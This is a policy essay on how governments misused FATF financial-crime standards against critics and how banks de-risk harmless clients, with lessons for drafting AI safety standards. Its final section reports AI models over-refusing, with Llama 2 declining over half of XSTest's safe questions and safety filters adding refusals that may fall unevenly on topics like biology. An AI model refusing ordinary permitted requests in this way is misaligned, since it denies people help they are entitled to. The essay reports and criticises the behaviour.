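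Côte d'Ivoire is a purer case of haste. *How Anti–Money Laundering and Counterterrorism Measures Affect Civil Society* (Nkouessom, 2026) covers it along with Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali, drawing mostly on legal texts and interviews with regulators, banks and NPOs. In June 2024 the Ivorian government issued an ordinance that made a directorate of the interior ministry the main supervisor of NPOs. It was reacting to a poor evaluation by its regional body and the prospect of being listed by the FATF, which did not happen until October 2024. The government consulted little beforehand and gave little guidance afterwards. The ordinance covered the whole sector, and NPOs complained mainly of delay, though some feared the ministry would politicise its new role before an election.

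In February 2025 Burkina Faso's military government suspended, with immediate effect, all NGOs and associations operating without its authorisation. That July it adopted a new law on associations, which officials justified partly by the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the old law, an association was legally registered if it heard nothing for two months after declaring itself. The new law treats the lack of a reply as a refusal. It also requires foreign associations to hold a permit that lasts two years, and it allows the cabinet to dissolve a group that would "discredit political institutions".

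Given the dates, fear of the FATF is a poor explanation for the new law. In 2019, regional assessors rated Burkina Faso non-compliant on Recommendation 8 because it had not studied which NPOs were at risk, had done no outreach and had no risk-based monitoring. Fixing these faults did not require a power to dissolve critics. By 2023 the rating had risen to "largely compliant", and in June 2025, a month before the new law, the FATF found that the country had substantially completed its action plan. On all four signs, the FATF standard looks like a pretext for the dissolution power. Another decree that year required official permission for surveys and interviews, which prevented Nkouessom's team from interviewing anyone in the country.

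A demand for results can lead governments to apply a standard in ways that fall between haste and misuse. The FATF's 2024 plan for Kenya also asked for more prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing, in line with the country's risks. A prosecutor who needs more cases may find it easier to charge a local activist than a launderer who uses shell companies. *PH exits FATF grey list*, by IBON, a Philippine research and campaigning group critical of the government, alleges that the Philippines did this, bringing a series of terrorist financing cases against activists and NGOs under a programme called "Project Exit Grey List". The FATF did not ask for cases against activists, but a target for the number of cases doesn't exclude them.

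Restrictions often remain after a country is delisted. The Civic Advisory Hub found that repression continued after delisting in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, and Nkouessom found that an ordinance in Mali had permanently strengthened state supervision of NPOs. A law stays in force until someone repeals it, and once a country is off the list, its finance ministry has nothing to gain by reopening the subject.

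Nigeria's record also shows that governments can undo a hasty rule. Besides freeing NPOs from bank-style duties, officials worked with them on a separate assessment of the sector's risks. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that, according to the head of the country's financial crime agency, the assessment allowed the authorities to spare the overwhelming majority of NPOs. He has an interest in saying so, but the reforms were also praised by the director of Spaces for Change, the civil society group that organised the conference where he spoke. She recalled that the first discussions were tense and mistrustful, and that it took about ten years to get this far.

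### Turning financial crime powers on critics

The largest collection of cases of deliberate misuse comes from RUSI's *Suppression Laundering*. Stephen Reimer and his colleagues recorded 126 targets in 34 countries across the Americas, Eurasia and Africa between 2013 and 2023. They also held 25 interviews and four roundtables. They counted a case only if they judged that the state had deliberately misused financial crime rules to suppress someone or to pursue another interest. They often inferred this from timing, such as a charge against a reformer in the middle of an election campaign. Most cases came from autocracies and partly democratic countries, and a handful came from democracies.

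Half the instances (63) did not involve an NPO. The targets were individual activists, journalists, media companies, opposition politicians and a few business people, and Recommendation 8 covers none of them.

Four sets of FATF rules had given governments the powers they used.

Recommendation 29 requires every country to have a financial intelligence unit that can ask banks for more information about their customers. The unit is supposed to be independent, but RUSI found that in some countries police or prosecutors told it whose accounts to look up. In others, they gave the unit "evidence" against a critic, which it treated as grounds for suspicion, allowing an investigation to begin. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *New Guide Highlights Abuse of FATF Tools in Tunisia*, the central bank that houses Tunisia's unit has answered directly to the executive since the country's autocratic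 turn in 2022.

Recommendation 4 lets authorities freeze assets on suspicion alone, before a trial, because a launderer who was warned would move the money. The text makes freezes reviewable in court "within a period of time" but does not specify the period. RUSI describes courts that never replied to an appeal or never set a hearing date, while an organisation's staff went unpaid.

Recommendations 3 and 5 require countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing. Where the law also allows long detention before trial, a government can hold a critic for a year without a conviction by bringing a weak charge and then dropping it. In a far worse case, a Southeast Asian government executed an opposition figure in July 2022 on charges that included terrorist financing.

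Recommendations 37 to 39 cover legal assistance and extradition between countries. RUSI found few abuses of these, but the best-known case shows how much damage a routine request can do. The Belarusian human rights campaigner Ales Bialiatski, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, kept his organisation's money in personal accounts in Poland and Lithuania after Belarus stripped the group of its legal status. Both countries gave Belarus his bank data when it asked, and Belarus used the data to bring tax charges against him in 2011. Officials in Warsaw and Vilnius unintentionally helped to jail him because they assumed, as is normal in such systems, that Belarus was acting in good faith. Poland and Lithuania apologised and suspended their legal assistance treaties with Belarus (Reimer 2026, *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space*).

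### Uganda, Turkey and India

In a private letter in 2012, the FATF warned Uganda's government that the country risked being put on the grey list unless it did more against money laundering and terrorist financing. A senior Ugandan official described the letter to Reuters, whose investigation appears in TRT World's *How FATF has been misused for political purposes around the world*. Within a year parliament had criminalised both and set up an intelligence unit, but the FATF still put Uganda on the list for three years.

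In 2017 Ugandan police raided the office of the charity ActionAid, and the authorities froze its accounts over allegations of money laundering and subversion. In December 2020, a month before President Yoweri Museveni stood for re-election, the authorities froze the accounts of three rights groups. They also arrested Nicholas Opiyo, a prominent human rights lawyer, on a charge of laundering money through an NGO he had founded. Opiyo called the charge "spurious" and later got bail. The electoral commission declared Museveni the winner. The government denied using the law against its critics.

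Nothing in that outline shows that the 2013 law was excessive. The FATF had asked for it, the standard required both offences and the intelligence unit, and parliament acted soon after a warning. Only the choice of targets and the timing, just before an election, point to misuse. Careful drafting can't prevent this kind of abuse, because the same provisions are needed against real launderers. In 2021 the FATF publicly urged Uganda to take a risk-based approach to supervising NPOs. That was sound advice about Recommendation 8, but the government had used a criminal charge and asset freezes rather than NPO supervision.

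In a 2019 evaluation, assessors found serious gaps in how Turkey carried out United Nations sanctions. They also advised it to focus on NPOs at higher risk of abuse, to "avoid restricting and disrupting legitimate NPO activities". In December 2020, parliament passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The government said the law would ensure full compliance with Security Council resolutions and the FATF's Recommendations.

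That was a fair description of the sanctions clauses, but the law also amended the rules on associations. The interior minister could now suspend an association and remove its board if one member or employee came under investigation. Associations had to notify officials before sending money abroad and needed permission for online fundraising appeals, and auditors could inspect them without giving a reason. Peters & Peters, a London law firm, quotes critics who point out that Turkish prosecutors regularly open terrorism investigations against people for lawful speech. An association could therefore lose its board because of one member's lawful speech. The assessors had asked for the sanctions clauses but advised against the restrictions on associations, which the law's title did not mention. The FATF put Turkey on the grey list ten months later.

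India's case is harder to judge. In 2020, as the country prepared for an evaluation, a junior home minister tweeted that the government would disrupt terrorist financing networks to meet FATF standards. That October the national counter-terrorism agency raided ten NGOs in Delhi and Indian-administered Kashmir. It said they had spent foreign money on "secessionist and terrorist activities", but arrested no one. Several of the groups told Reuters they provided aid or researched abuses by the security forces. One said officers had taken files on torture victims, and that it had stopped its research for fear of reprisals. The home affairs ministry declined to comment.

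The government may have raided the groups to have results to show its assessors, to stop research into torture, or both. The timing is consistent with the first motive and the choice of targets with the second. The chairman of Charity Alliance, one of the groups raided, said the agency had produced no evidence of a crime. If it has evidence, a court could settle the matter, and that is a good reason to ask governments to bring a charge or return the files within a fixed time.

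The FATF has sometimes objected publicly. In July 2020 Serbia's finance ministry investigated 20 people and 37 organisations, including journalists' associations and the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, for money laundering and terrorist financing. U4 reports that when UN experts complained, the FATF's president replied that using its standards to oppress human rights was "categorically unacceptable". But the FATF had no penalty to back up this objection. In October 2022 it took Nicaragua off the grey list while saying it was "strongly concerned" that the country's misapplication of the standards was suppressing its non-profit sector.

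More recently, governments have used the language of financial crime to justify laws against foreign funding. Reimer reports that Slovakia's government presented restrictions on NGOs as a response to FATF recommendations, and that its constitutional court struck them down. A Hungarian bill of May 2025 would have gone further by using financial crime controls themselves. Banks would have had to look for foreign donations to civil society groups and treat the groups' leaders as "politically exposed persons", a category meant for people with unusual opportunities for corruption, such as ministers and heads of state companies. The Hungarian bankers' association said the law was impossible to comply with, mainly for reasons of cost and practicality. In March 2026 Georgia made it an aggravating circumstance to launder money for political activity related to Georgia. Reimer fears that Georgia could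 now open laundering cases against exiled groups and ask their host countries for bank data, as Belarus did. This has not yet been shown to have happened.

### What the cases cannot show

None of this evidence gives a rate of misuse. RUSI looked for abuses to help people resist them, and nobody knows how many freezes or prosecutions took place in the same 34 countries over the same decade. Most of them may have been proper. RUSI also argues that governments can easily hide their victims from the FATF, so the true number of abuses could be far above 126. Reimer's accompanying guide, *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards*, does not try to compare these abuses with the misuse of other laws, so nobody can tell whether financial crime law is more dangerous than tax law or libel law.

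Interpol, the international police organisation, shows what better records could reveal. It circulates "red notices" about wanted people, and an independent commission reviews complaints against them. According to leaked data that Reimer cites, 700 people named in Russian notices complained over ten years, and at least 400 of them succeeded. These figures don't give the rate of misuse across all Russian notices, since people with strong cases are more likely to complain, but they are much better evidence than a collection of anecdotes.

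Some of these governments would surely have repressed their critics without the FATF. Burkina Faso had two coups in the year before its Recommendation 8 rating improved. Belarus needed only a tax charge to act against its critics. Zimbabwe's government drafted a restrictive bill on charities, saying the FATF required it, but let the bill lapse after campaigners appealed to the World Bank and others. The president signed a new version in April 2025, three years after Zimbabwe had left the grey list.

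Even so, the standards probably made repression easier. Belarus could not have seen Bialiatski's foreign accounts without other countries' cooperation, and Uganda created its intelligence unit under pressure from the FATF. A government can also expect less criticism from foreign ministries when it says it is carrying out a rule they helped write. My guess is that the effect is largest in countries where courts and newspapers still have some power, because a government there needs a good excuse.

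Researchers could test this in a few years by comparing new laws on NPOs in poorer countries just above the $10 billion asset threshold for priority review with those in countries just below it, although there may be too few countries for a firm answer. U4 cites a 2018 study by Koo and Murdie that found no link between legal restrictions on civil society and the number of terrorist attacks. Governments may restrict civil society most where they expect attacks, which could hide a preventive effect, but nobody has shown one.

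### Powers an AI safety standard could create

An AI standard would need some powers to be worth having. Each power in the table has a good use, but a hostile government could also turn it against its critics.

| Power | Proper use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Regulators learn how a model failed and warn others | Officials define a leak or a protest as an incident and collect the conversations behind it |
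| Access to unreleased models | Testers look for dangerous abilities before the public can use them | Officials demand changes to political answers, or keep the vulnerabilities for their own hacking |
| Access to user data | Investigators trace someone who used a model in an attack | Police identify the journalist who asked about the president's companies |
| Licences and suspensions | A regulator stops the release of a dangerous model | A regulator delays or closes a developer whose model embarrasses the government |
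| Content tests | Testers check whether a model explains how to make a weapon | Testers check whether a model criticises the ruling party |

User data deserves the most caution. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the law lets an AI safety institute request a list of every user who asked about the software flaw they exploited. The list would include the criminals, along with security testers and perhaps a reporter investigating spyware that her own government had bought. If institutes shared such lists across borders as freely as financial intelligence units share bank data, a foreign government could get her name without breaking any rule.

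The FATF tried to prevent this by requiring financial intelligence units to be independent, but RUSI still found units that took orders from the police. It is safer not to give an institute users' names at all. An incident report can describe what the model did, which safeguard failed and how the company fixed it, without identifying anyone. Police who need a name can ask a judge for a warrant.

An AI standard that lets governments suspend models should set a time limit in the same clause that grants the power. FATF Recommendation 4 has no such limit for asset freezes. The AI standard could say that a suspension lapses after, for example, 30 days unless a court extends it on evidence the developer has seen. A government would easily meet that condition for a dangerous model.

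### Safety tests with a political meaning

China already runs safety evaluations that cover much more than the international network means by the term. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports the filing process they must complete. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The regulator can take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

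The standard lists 31 risks. Most, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and disclosure of trade secrets, would be familiar anywhere. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values". These include promoting terrorism and pornography, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk involving socialist values or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

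A single pass rate treats very different failures alike. If testers asked each question in a bank of the minimum size once, a model that failed all 50 questions on terrorism and all 20 on endangering someone's health would still pass, with a score of 96.5%. The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model evading its operators' control, which are the main concerns of the AI safety institutes.

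Other countries could copy one feature of the standard, which also requires providers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture as well as gender and health. This discourages companies from making their models refuse every sensitive question. But when a model has to answer a question about the political system without harming the national image, few answers are acceptable. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots all followed the official line when questioned in simplified Chinese, sometimes in the government's own words.

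Companies can't always tell what the test requires. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese officials were testing AI models with questions about politics and President Xi Jinping, and that one company failed the first round for reasons it did not understand. It passed after guessing what to change. Vague tests encourage companies to go further than officials would ask. The standard also affects users, because providers must screen what people type and set rules for suspending those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information.

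China doesn't claim that an international standard requires any of this, so it isn't misusing one. Its political aims are in the open. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also describes serious work on incident reporting and emergency response. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

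If an international standard asked countries to "require safety evaluations before release", China could truthfully say that it does. So could any government that copied only the political questions from China's evaluations, and an assessor with a yes-or-no form would have to give it credit.

Russia is moving in a similar direction. The law firm Denuo describes a draft that would require developers who want "sovereign" or "national" status for a model to have the model verified against traditional Russian moral values. A revised version in June 2026 kept a values condition, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expected the detailed regulations to start appearing that autumn. The condition is narrower than China's test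 because it applies only to models whose developers want that status.

There is no known case of a government citing an international AI safety standard to punish a critic, as governments have cited the FATF, but that may only be because hardly any such standards exist yet. Drafters could make it easier to refute a government that misused a standard this way by naming the abilities that an evaluation must cover, such as help with biological weapons, and stating that tests of political opinions do not count towards compliance. China would probably object to excluding political tests, but drafters could still keep the list of abilities, and assessors could give credit only for tests of those abilities.

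## How banks and other private firms over-apply a standard

Banks do most of the daily work that the FATF standards call for, and they have their own reasons to do more than the standards require. For example, a bank can close a charity's account even if no official has looked into the charity.

Since October 2014, the FATF has defined de-risking as ending or restricting business with clients, or with whole categories of clients, "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". The definition depends on how the bank reached its decision. If a bank reads a charity's accounts, asks about three payments to an unknown company, gets no sensible answer and closes the account, it is following the risk-based approach. If it closes the same account because it no longer wants clients who send money to Syria, it is de-risking, even if the charity would have failed a proper check. The FATF team that studied the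 standards' side effects in 2021 based the distinction on whether the bank had assessed, case by case, the risk and its own ability to reduce it. "De-banking" is a wider term for any loss of financial services, whatever the reason.

Customers often can't tell which of the two has happened. Banks seldom explain a closure, and a bank that has reported a client to the authorities is not allowed to tell the client. Surveys of charities therefore count closed accounts and late payments, only some of which are de-risking in the strict sense.

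### Late payments and lost accounts

The best-known American figures come from the Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (February 2017). Two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, and some delays lasted months. A third had paid higher fees, 26% had faced unusual requests for documents, and 15% had such problems constantly or regularly. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports from the same survey that only 6% had accounts closed and 10% had been refused as customers by a bank.

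Two clinics for Syrian refugees, in Saida and Akkar, closed because their funders couldn't get money to them. In the same survey, 42% of non-profits reported carrying cash when they could not send money in time. Cash is easier to steal and harder to trace than a transfer, so some of the banks' caution made terrorist financing easier.

British surveys found higher rates in narrower groups. In a 2017 Charity Finance Group survey of 34 international charities, four-fifths had had trouble with their bank accounts and a seventh, or about five charities, had lost accounts, according to Civil Society's *Most aid charities' bank accounts impacted by counter-terrorism regulations, finds report* (2018). Muslim Charities Forum's *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities* reports that banks had rejected account requests from 68% of Muslim charities and completely closed the accounts of 42%.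 Middle East Eye described the 68% as charities that had difficulty opening an account, which is a milder claim. Merrick's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* (2025) also gives the 42% figure. It cites an aid worker who said that local suppliers in the Middle East came to the charity's offices and demanded their money at gunpoint because banks were holding up transfers.

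Charities that have had trouble with their bank are more likely to answer a survey about banks, and campaigning groups ran most of these surveys. The figures for Muslim aid charities are also weak evidence about charities in general. However, Spencer and Alderson (2025), who study humanitarian finance, also concluded that de-risking disproportionately affects local groups, notably women-led and Muslim faith-based ones.

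Small groups have trouble with banks even when nobody suspects them of financing terrorism. CFG's *2026 Charity Banking Report* (2026) collected 2,416 responses between February and April 2026, mostly from youth groups, especially Girlguiding units. Of the respondents, 53% had trouble changing the people authorised to use their account. One volunteer wrote that the bank insisted a Brownie unit was a company and threatened to close its account. Banks earn little from small customers with unusual legal forms and treat them badly, so some of the problems aid charities report would presumably have happened without the FATF.

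Migrants who send money home often use small transfer firms, which need bank accounts themselves. In 2013 Barclays told most of its money-transfer clients that it would close their accounts, saying that some lacked proper checks against crime. One of the clients losing its account was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia. It won a temporary injunction and later a settlement that gave it time to make other arrangements, but most transfer firms can't afford to take a bank to court.

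De-risking also affects banks themselves. A bank with no branch in a country pays people there through an account at another bank, called a correspondent. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) used SWIFT messages to count these relationships from 2011 to 2018. The number kept falling after their study. Trade Treasury Payments (2026) reports a drop of about a quarter between 2011 and 2022, and a slower decline since. Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reports a 22% fall since 2011, with the largest decline in Latin America and the smallest in North America.

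Smets (2025), an official of the Bank for International Settlements, pointed out in the speech *Cross-border payments* that payment volumes rose while the number of correspondent banks fell, so weak demand doesn't explain the fall. Prices tend to be higher when there are fewer correspondents. Sending $200 abroad cost 6.5% on average in early 2025, or $13, while a fast domestic payment typically costs well under 1%. Part of the difference comes from currency conversion, and part from every bank in the chain repeating the checks.

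The fall in correspondent relationships overstates the loss of access, though. A country that goes from forty correspondents to thirty loses little access, while one that goes from two to one has a serious problem, and a global percentage doesn't show the difference.

### The programme that paid out 8%

The FATF grey-listed Cameroon in June 2023. Just Security, drawing on the Civic Advisory Hub's research, reports that the World Bank disbursed only 8% of the funds for a major programme there. It attributes this to heavier checks, long delays, returned transfers and frozen accounts, and adds that many civil society groups lost banking services altogether. Nkouessom similarly found that Cameroonian banks, under pressure from the regional regulator, apply blanket measures that burden groups in politically sensitive regions the most, and that some of those groups have stopped lawful human rights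 work to avoid trouble with their bank.

The 8% is weak evidence on its own. Just Security doesn't name the programme or say how long it had been running, and programmes usually pay out very little in their first year. Lenders also pay out slowly in Cameroon for reasons other than de-risking. According to Investir au Cameroun's *New AfDB Financing for Cameroon Totals CFA833.8B Since 2023* (2026), the African Development Bank had disbursed only 26% of its financing for the country by July 2026. In February it classed 48% of its projects there as in critical difficulty. De-risking may account for part of the gap between 8% and 26%, but the two lenders' projects are too different for the gap to be a good estimate of its effect.

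### Why a bank closes a harmless account

A bank can reach this result without prejudice against charities. In a hypothetical case, a small aid charity's account earns the bank $2,000 a year and costs $1,500 a year to check. The bank's compliance department thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that the charity will turn out to have paid a terrorist and that a regulator will impose a $50 million penalty, which adds an expected cost of $5,000 a year ($50 million ÷ 10,000).

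Suppose the regulator accepts a written record of sensible checks as a defence, and that this cuts the chance of a penalty to 1 in 200,000.

| Per account, per year | No accepted defence | Documented checks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of checks | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Chance of a $50 million penalty | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected cost of penalty | $5,000 | $250 |
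| Profit or loss | −$4,500 | +$250 |
| Decision | Close | Keep |

The tiny chance of a penalty matters because the bank has many such clients. With 10,000 of them, it would earn $5 million a year after the cost of checks but expect to pay one $50 million penalty a year. If the regulator accepts the records, the bank would expect a penalty about once in twenty years.

The account breaks even at a 1-in-100,000 chance of a penalty, where the expected penalty equals the $500 left after the checks. Even with the defence, the bank's profit is so small that it would close the account if writing up the record cost another $300. Cutting the cost of the checks from $1,500 to $500 wouldn't be enough on its own, because the bank would still lose $3,500 a year if the chance of a penalty stayed at 1 in 10,000.

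The table leaves out the charity's loss, and the bank would make the same decision even if closing the account shut a clinic. It also leaves out whether the documented checks make terrorist financing any less likely. The checks lower the chance of a penalty twentyfold, but the charity may be just as likely to pay a terrorist as before. A regulator should therefore accept a record only if the checks behind it had a fair chance of finding the problem. Otherwise the bank can avoid penalties by documenting checks that don't reduce the risk.

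In practice, compliance staff can't observe these probabilities, and they remember the largest fines. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over Mexican drug money and sanctions breaches. The case had little to do with charities, but a penalty that large would make a manager nervous about a client who wires money to Yemen.

### Profit or fear

The FATF and the non-profits disagree about which part of that calculation causes the harm. The 2021 team thought profitability was the main driver. It noted that high compliance costs reduce profits, but that some of those costs have nothing to do with financial crime. It also listed fear of supervisors, lower appetite for risk, concern for reputation and misapplied rules as drivers. It thought the rules against financial crime were not the main cause, though their role was unclear. The team was summarising existing research, and its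 synopsis is not a formal FATF position.

Non-profits put more emphasis on the role of supervisors. In the Charity & Security Network's announcement of its 2017 survey, Scott Paul of the aid group Oxfam America complained that regulators "impose steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance". The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) argued in 2025 that bank supervisors know little about the humanitarian exemptions in sanctions law and have a zero-tolerance attitude.

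The FATF and charities each have an interest in their own explanation. The FATF would rather its rules weren't to blame, and charities would rather the cause were something a regulator can fix than the fact that small charities are unprofitable customers.

The two explanations also overlap. In the invented example, the bank closes the account because it loses money, and it loses money because of the penalty. A banker who filled in a questionnaire could honestly tick "profitability" or "fear of regulators", so surveys of bankers won't settle the matter. Better evidence would come from cases where one of the two changes and the other stays the same:

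- **Price.** A charity could offer to pay for its own checks. If the bank agrees, cost was the obstacle. If it would agree only for several times that amount, or not at all, it is worried about something else.
- **Similar customers.** A village choir and a small charity that works in Syria can have the same income and equally awkward paperwork. If banks drop the second far more often, low profit can't be the whole reason.
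- **Timing.** A fine on a rival bank, or a written assurance from a supervisor, changes the fear of a penalty overnight. The cost of checks takes longer to change. Closures in the following months would show how much the fear matters.

The available evidence of this kind is mixed. Rice and colleagues found that correspondent banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance, which suggests that risk matters, although many of those countries are also small markets. But American non-profits reported delays on transfers to every part of the world, including places with little or no terrorism. RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* found no consistent data on how grey-listing affects people's access to banking. The best data would be banks' own records of which clients they dropped, how much they had earned from each and what reason staff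 recorded. Supervisors could ask for these records.

For now, the most plausible explanation is that the causes differ by customer. Cost probably explains most of the Brownies' trouble. Even allowing for differences between the surveys, it doesn't easily explain why 42% of the Muslim charities surveyed had lost their banking services, while 6% of American non-profits working abroad had lost an account.

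### What the FATF changed in 2025

The FATF team did admit one flaw in the standards themselves. Enhanced checks were mandatory where risk was high, but simplified checks were only optional where it was low, and they came with conditions and warnings. The team thought this emphasis appropriate for a body that fights financial crime, but conceded that making simplified checks optional may have deterred governments and firms from using them, and that the countries that most needed exemptions and simpler checks underused them. A bank broke no rule by investigating a low-risk customer, such as a pensioner, as thoroughly as a high-risk one, but lighter checks relied on a permission that its government might never have written into law.

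In February 2025, the FATF made several changes to Recommendation 1 and related texts besides telling countries to allow and encourage simplified checks (FATF, 2025). Banks must now consider varying their measures with the type and level of risk. Members replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout and defined the new term to mean that a measure must fit the risk as well as reduce it. Opening an account remotely now counts as a possible sign of higher risk only if the bank has no suitable safeguards. To avoid "overcompliance", supervisors must also review and take into account what a bank already does to reduce its risks.

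In the invented example, the new wording on simplified checks could reduce the $1,500. Only the duty on supervisors affects the $5,000, and it is the weakest of the changes. It requires supervisors to consider whether a bank is doing too much, but adds no penalty for banks that shut out harmless clients. Paul's 2017 complaint is still largely correct.

In June 2025 the FATF followed up with guidance on financial inclusion and revised its assessment method to match, so national reviews should now take more account of proportionality. The guidance gives practical examples. Sweden's bankers' association and migration agency set up an online process that confirms asylum seekers' identities so that they can open accounts. The Dutch banking association published a baseline that sorts dealings with high-risk countries into low, neutral and high-risk cases and specifies what a bank should do in each.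 Singapore's central bank works with retail banks to offer limited accounts for basic needs to higher-risk customers, such as people convicted of serious financial crimes. The banks monitor these accounts closely. They must also document their risk assessments and offer a clear review when they reject a customer or close an account.

These are good examples, but they were already running when the FATF described them, so they don't show that the guidance changed anything. More recent signs are mixed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)'s brief *De-risking the Non-Profit Sector* (2026) praises a Dutch standard on customer checks for non-profits that banks, regulators and civil society developed together. It also reports that several large European banks now involve human rights staff in decisions about non-profit clients. But it still describes civil society groups as "increasingly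 excluded" from banking. ECNL wrote the brief with the human rights lead at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, who sits on ECNL's supervisory council, so the positive examples come from people involved in them.

ECNL hopes that the EU's directive on corporate due diligence will make banks liable for harmful account closures. That seems optimistic, because the directive, as adopted in 2024, does not count a bank's customers among the business partners that the bank must examine.

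Banks outside Europe show less sign of change. Nkouessom found that banks in Mali still treated non-profits as high-risk after the country left the grey list in June 2025, and that banks in Côte d'Ivoire were being cautious while they waited for clear instructions. Just Security reports that many banks keep blanket restrictions even where a national assessment has rated most non-profits as low risk. It may be too early to see change, because the new text has to pass through national laws, supervisors' manuals and each bank's internal policy before a clerk acts on it.

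Banks can improve when someone shows them the problem. In CFG's surveys, the share of charities with trouble changing signatories fell from 75% in 2024 to 53% in 2026, after several banks improved the process and CFG trained staff at one of them. Over the same period, complaints about bank charges rose from 20% to 37%. Charities dislike the fees, but a bank that charges small customers for the cost of serving them has one less reason to drop them.

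### The firms that would apply AI standards

Governments that write AI safety standards will also depend on private firms to apply them. Each kind of firm has a cheap way to comply that would shut out people the standard does not target.

| Firm | What a standard might ask | The cheap way to comply | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Know who rents large amounts of computing power | Refuse customers who are foreign or hard to verify | Universities and start-ups abroad |
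| Model developer | Keep dangerous help away from criminals | Train the model to refuse whole subjects | Biologists and security testers |
| Hosting platform | Take down models that are dangerous without safeguards | Delete every model with altered safeguards | Researchers who study safeguards |
| Insurer | Cover only firms that test their models | Exclude AI from the policy | Small firms that use AI |

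The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A blanket exclusion is de-risking in the FATF's sense, because the insurer avoids the risk instead of pricing it.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) explicitly proposes extending the kind of customer checks that banks do to cloud providers. Under the proposal, the US government would require providers to check the identity of customers who rent a great deal of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government could adjust the computing-power threshold, which would be set to spare developers who aren't working on the most advanced models.

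A threshold of this kind can easily spare small users. A top chip of the 2023 generation does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a university group that rents eight of them for a week can perform at most about 5 × 10²¹ operations. California's rules for frontier developers begin at 10²⁶, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The US Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 was much wider. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even on a free trial, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. They would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign. A student in Nairobi with a $20 account would have cost more to verify than she would ever pay, just as the charity costs the bank more to check than it brings in.

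The wider rule has some merit, because a high threshold would miss a criminal who runs a hacking tool, which takes far less computing power than training a model. But he can get around the wider rule by using a stolen identity or someone else's account, which the student can't do.

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule targets Chinese laboratories' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which had let them use the chips without importing them. An operator in Malaysia, for example, now has to work out which of its customers are Chinese companies and how much computing power they use. It could check ownership and usage case by case, or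 it could turn away anyone with a Chinese address, shareholder or surname. It will be tempted to turn them away, because losing its supply of chips would ruin the business and losing a few small clients would not. The rule is only weeks old, and there is no evidence yet of how operators have responded.

### Legitimate users who get refused

Developers of AI models already turn away harmless users. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, wholly or partly refused well over half. Particular words triggered the refusals, much as payment software stops a transfer because "Syria" appears in the reference.

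Safeguards have become more precise since then. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. That is impressive, but it still amounts to 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly. If 1% of conversations were about biology and every extra refusal fell on them, the filters would block 38% of those conversations. The true share is surely lower, and developers could reveal it by publishing refusal rates by subject instead of one average.

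Researchers who test the models have a different problem, because they break the terms of service on purpose. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that developers' rules and account suspensions discourage good-faith safety research. Around that time, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image model would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney had a commercial reason to stop him, so the ban looks more like a misuse of its rules than caution. A safety standard that required developers to suspend suspicious accounts would give companies a better excuse for such bans.

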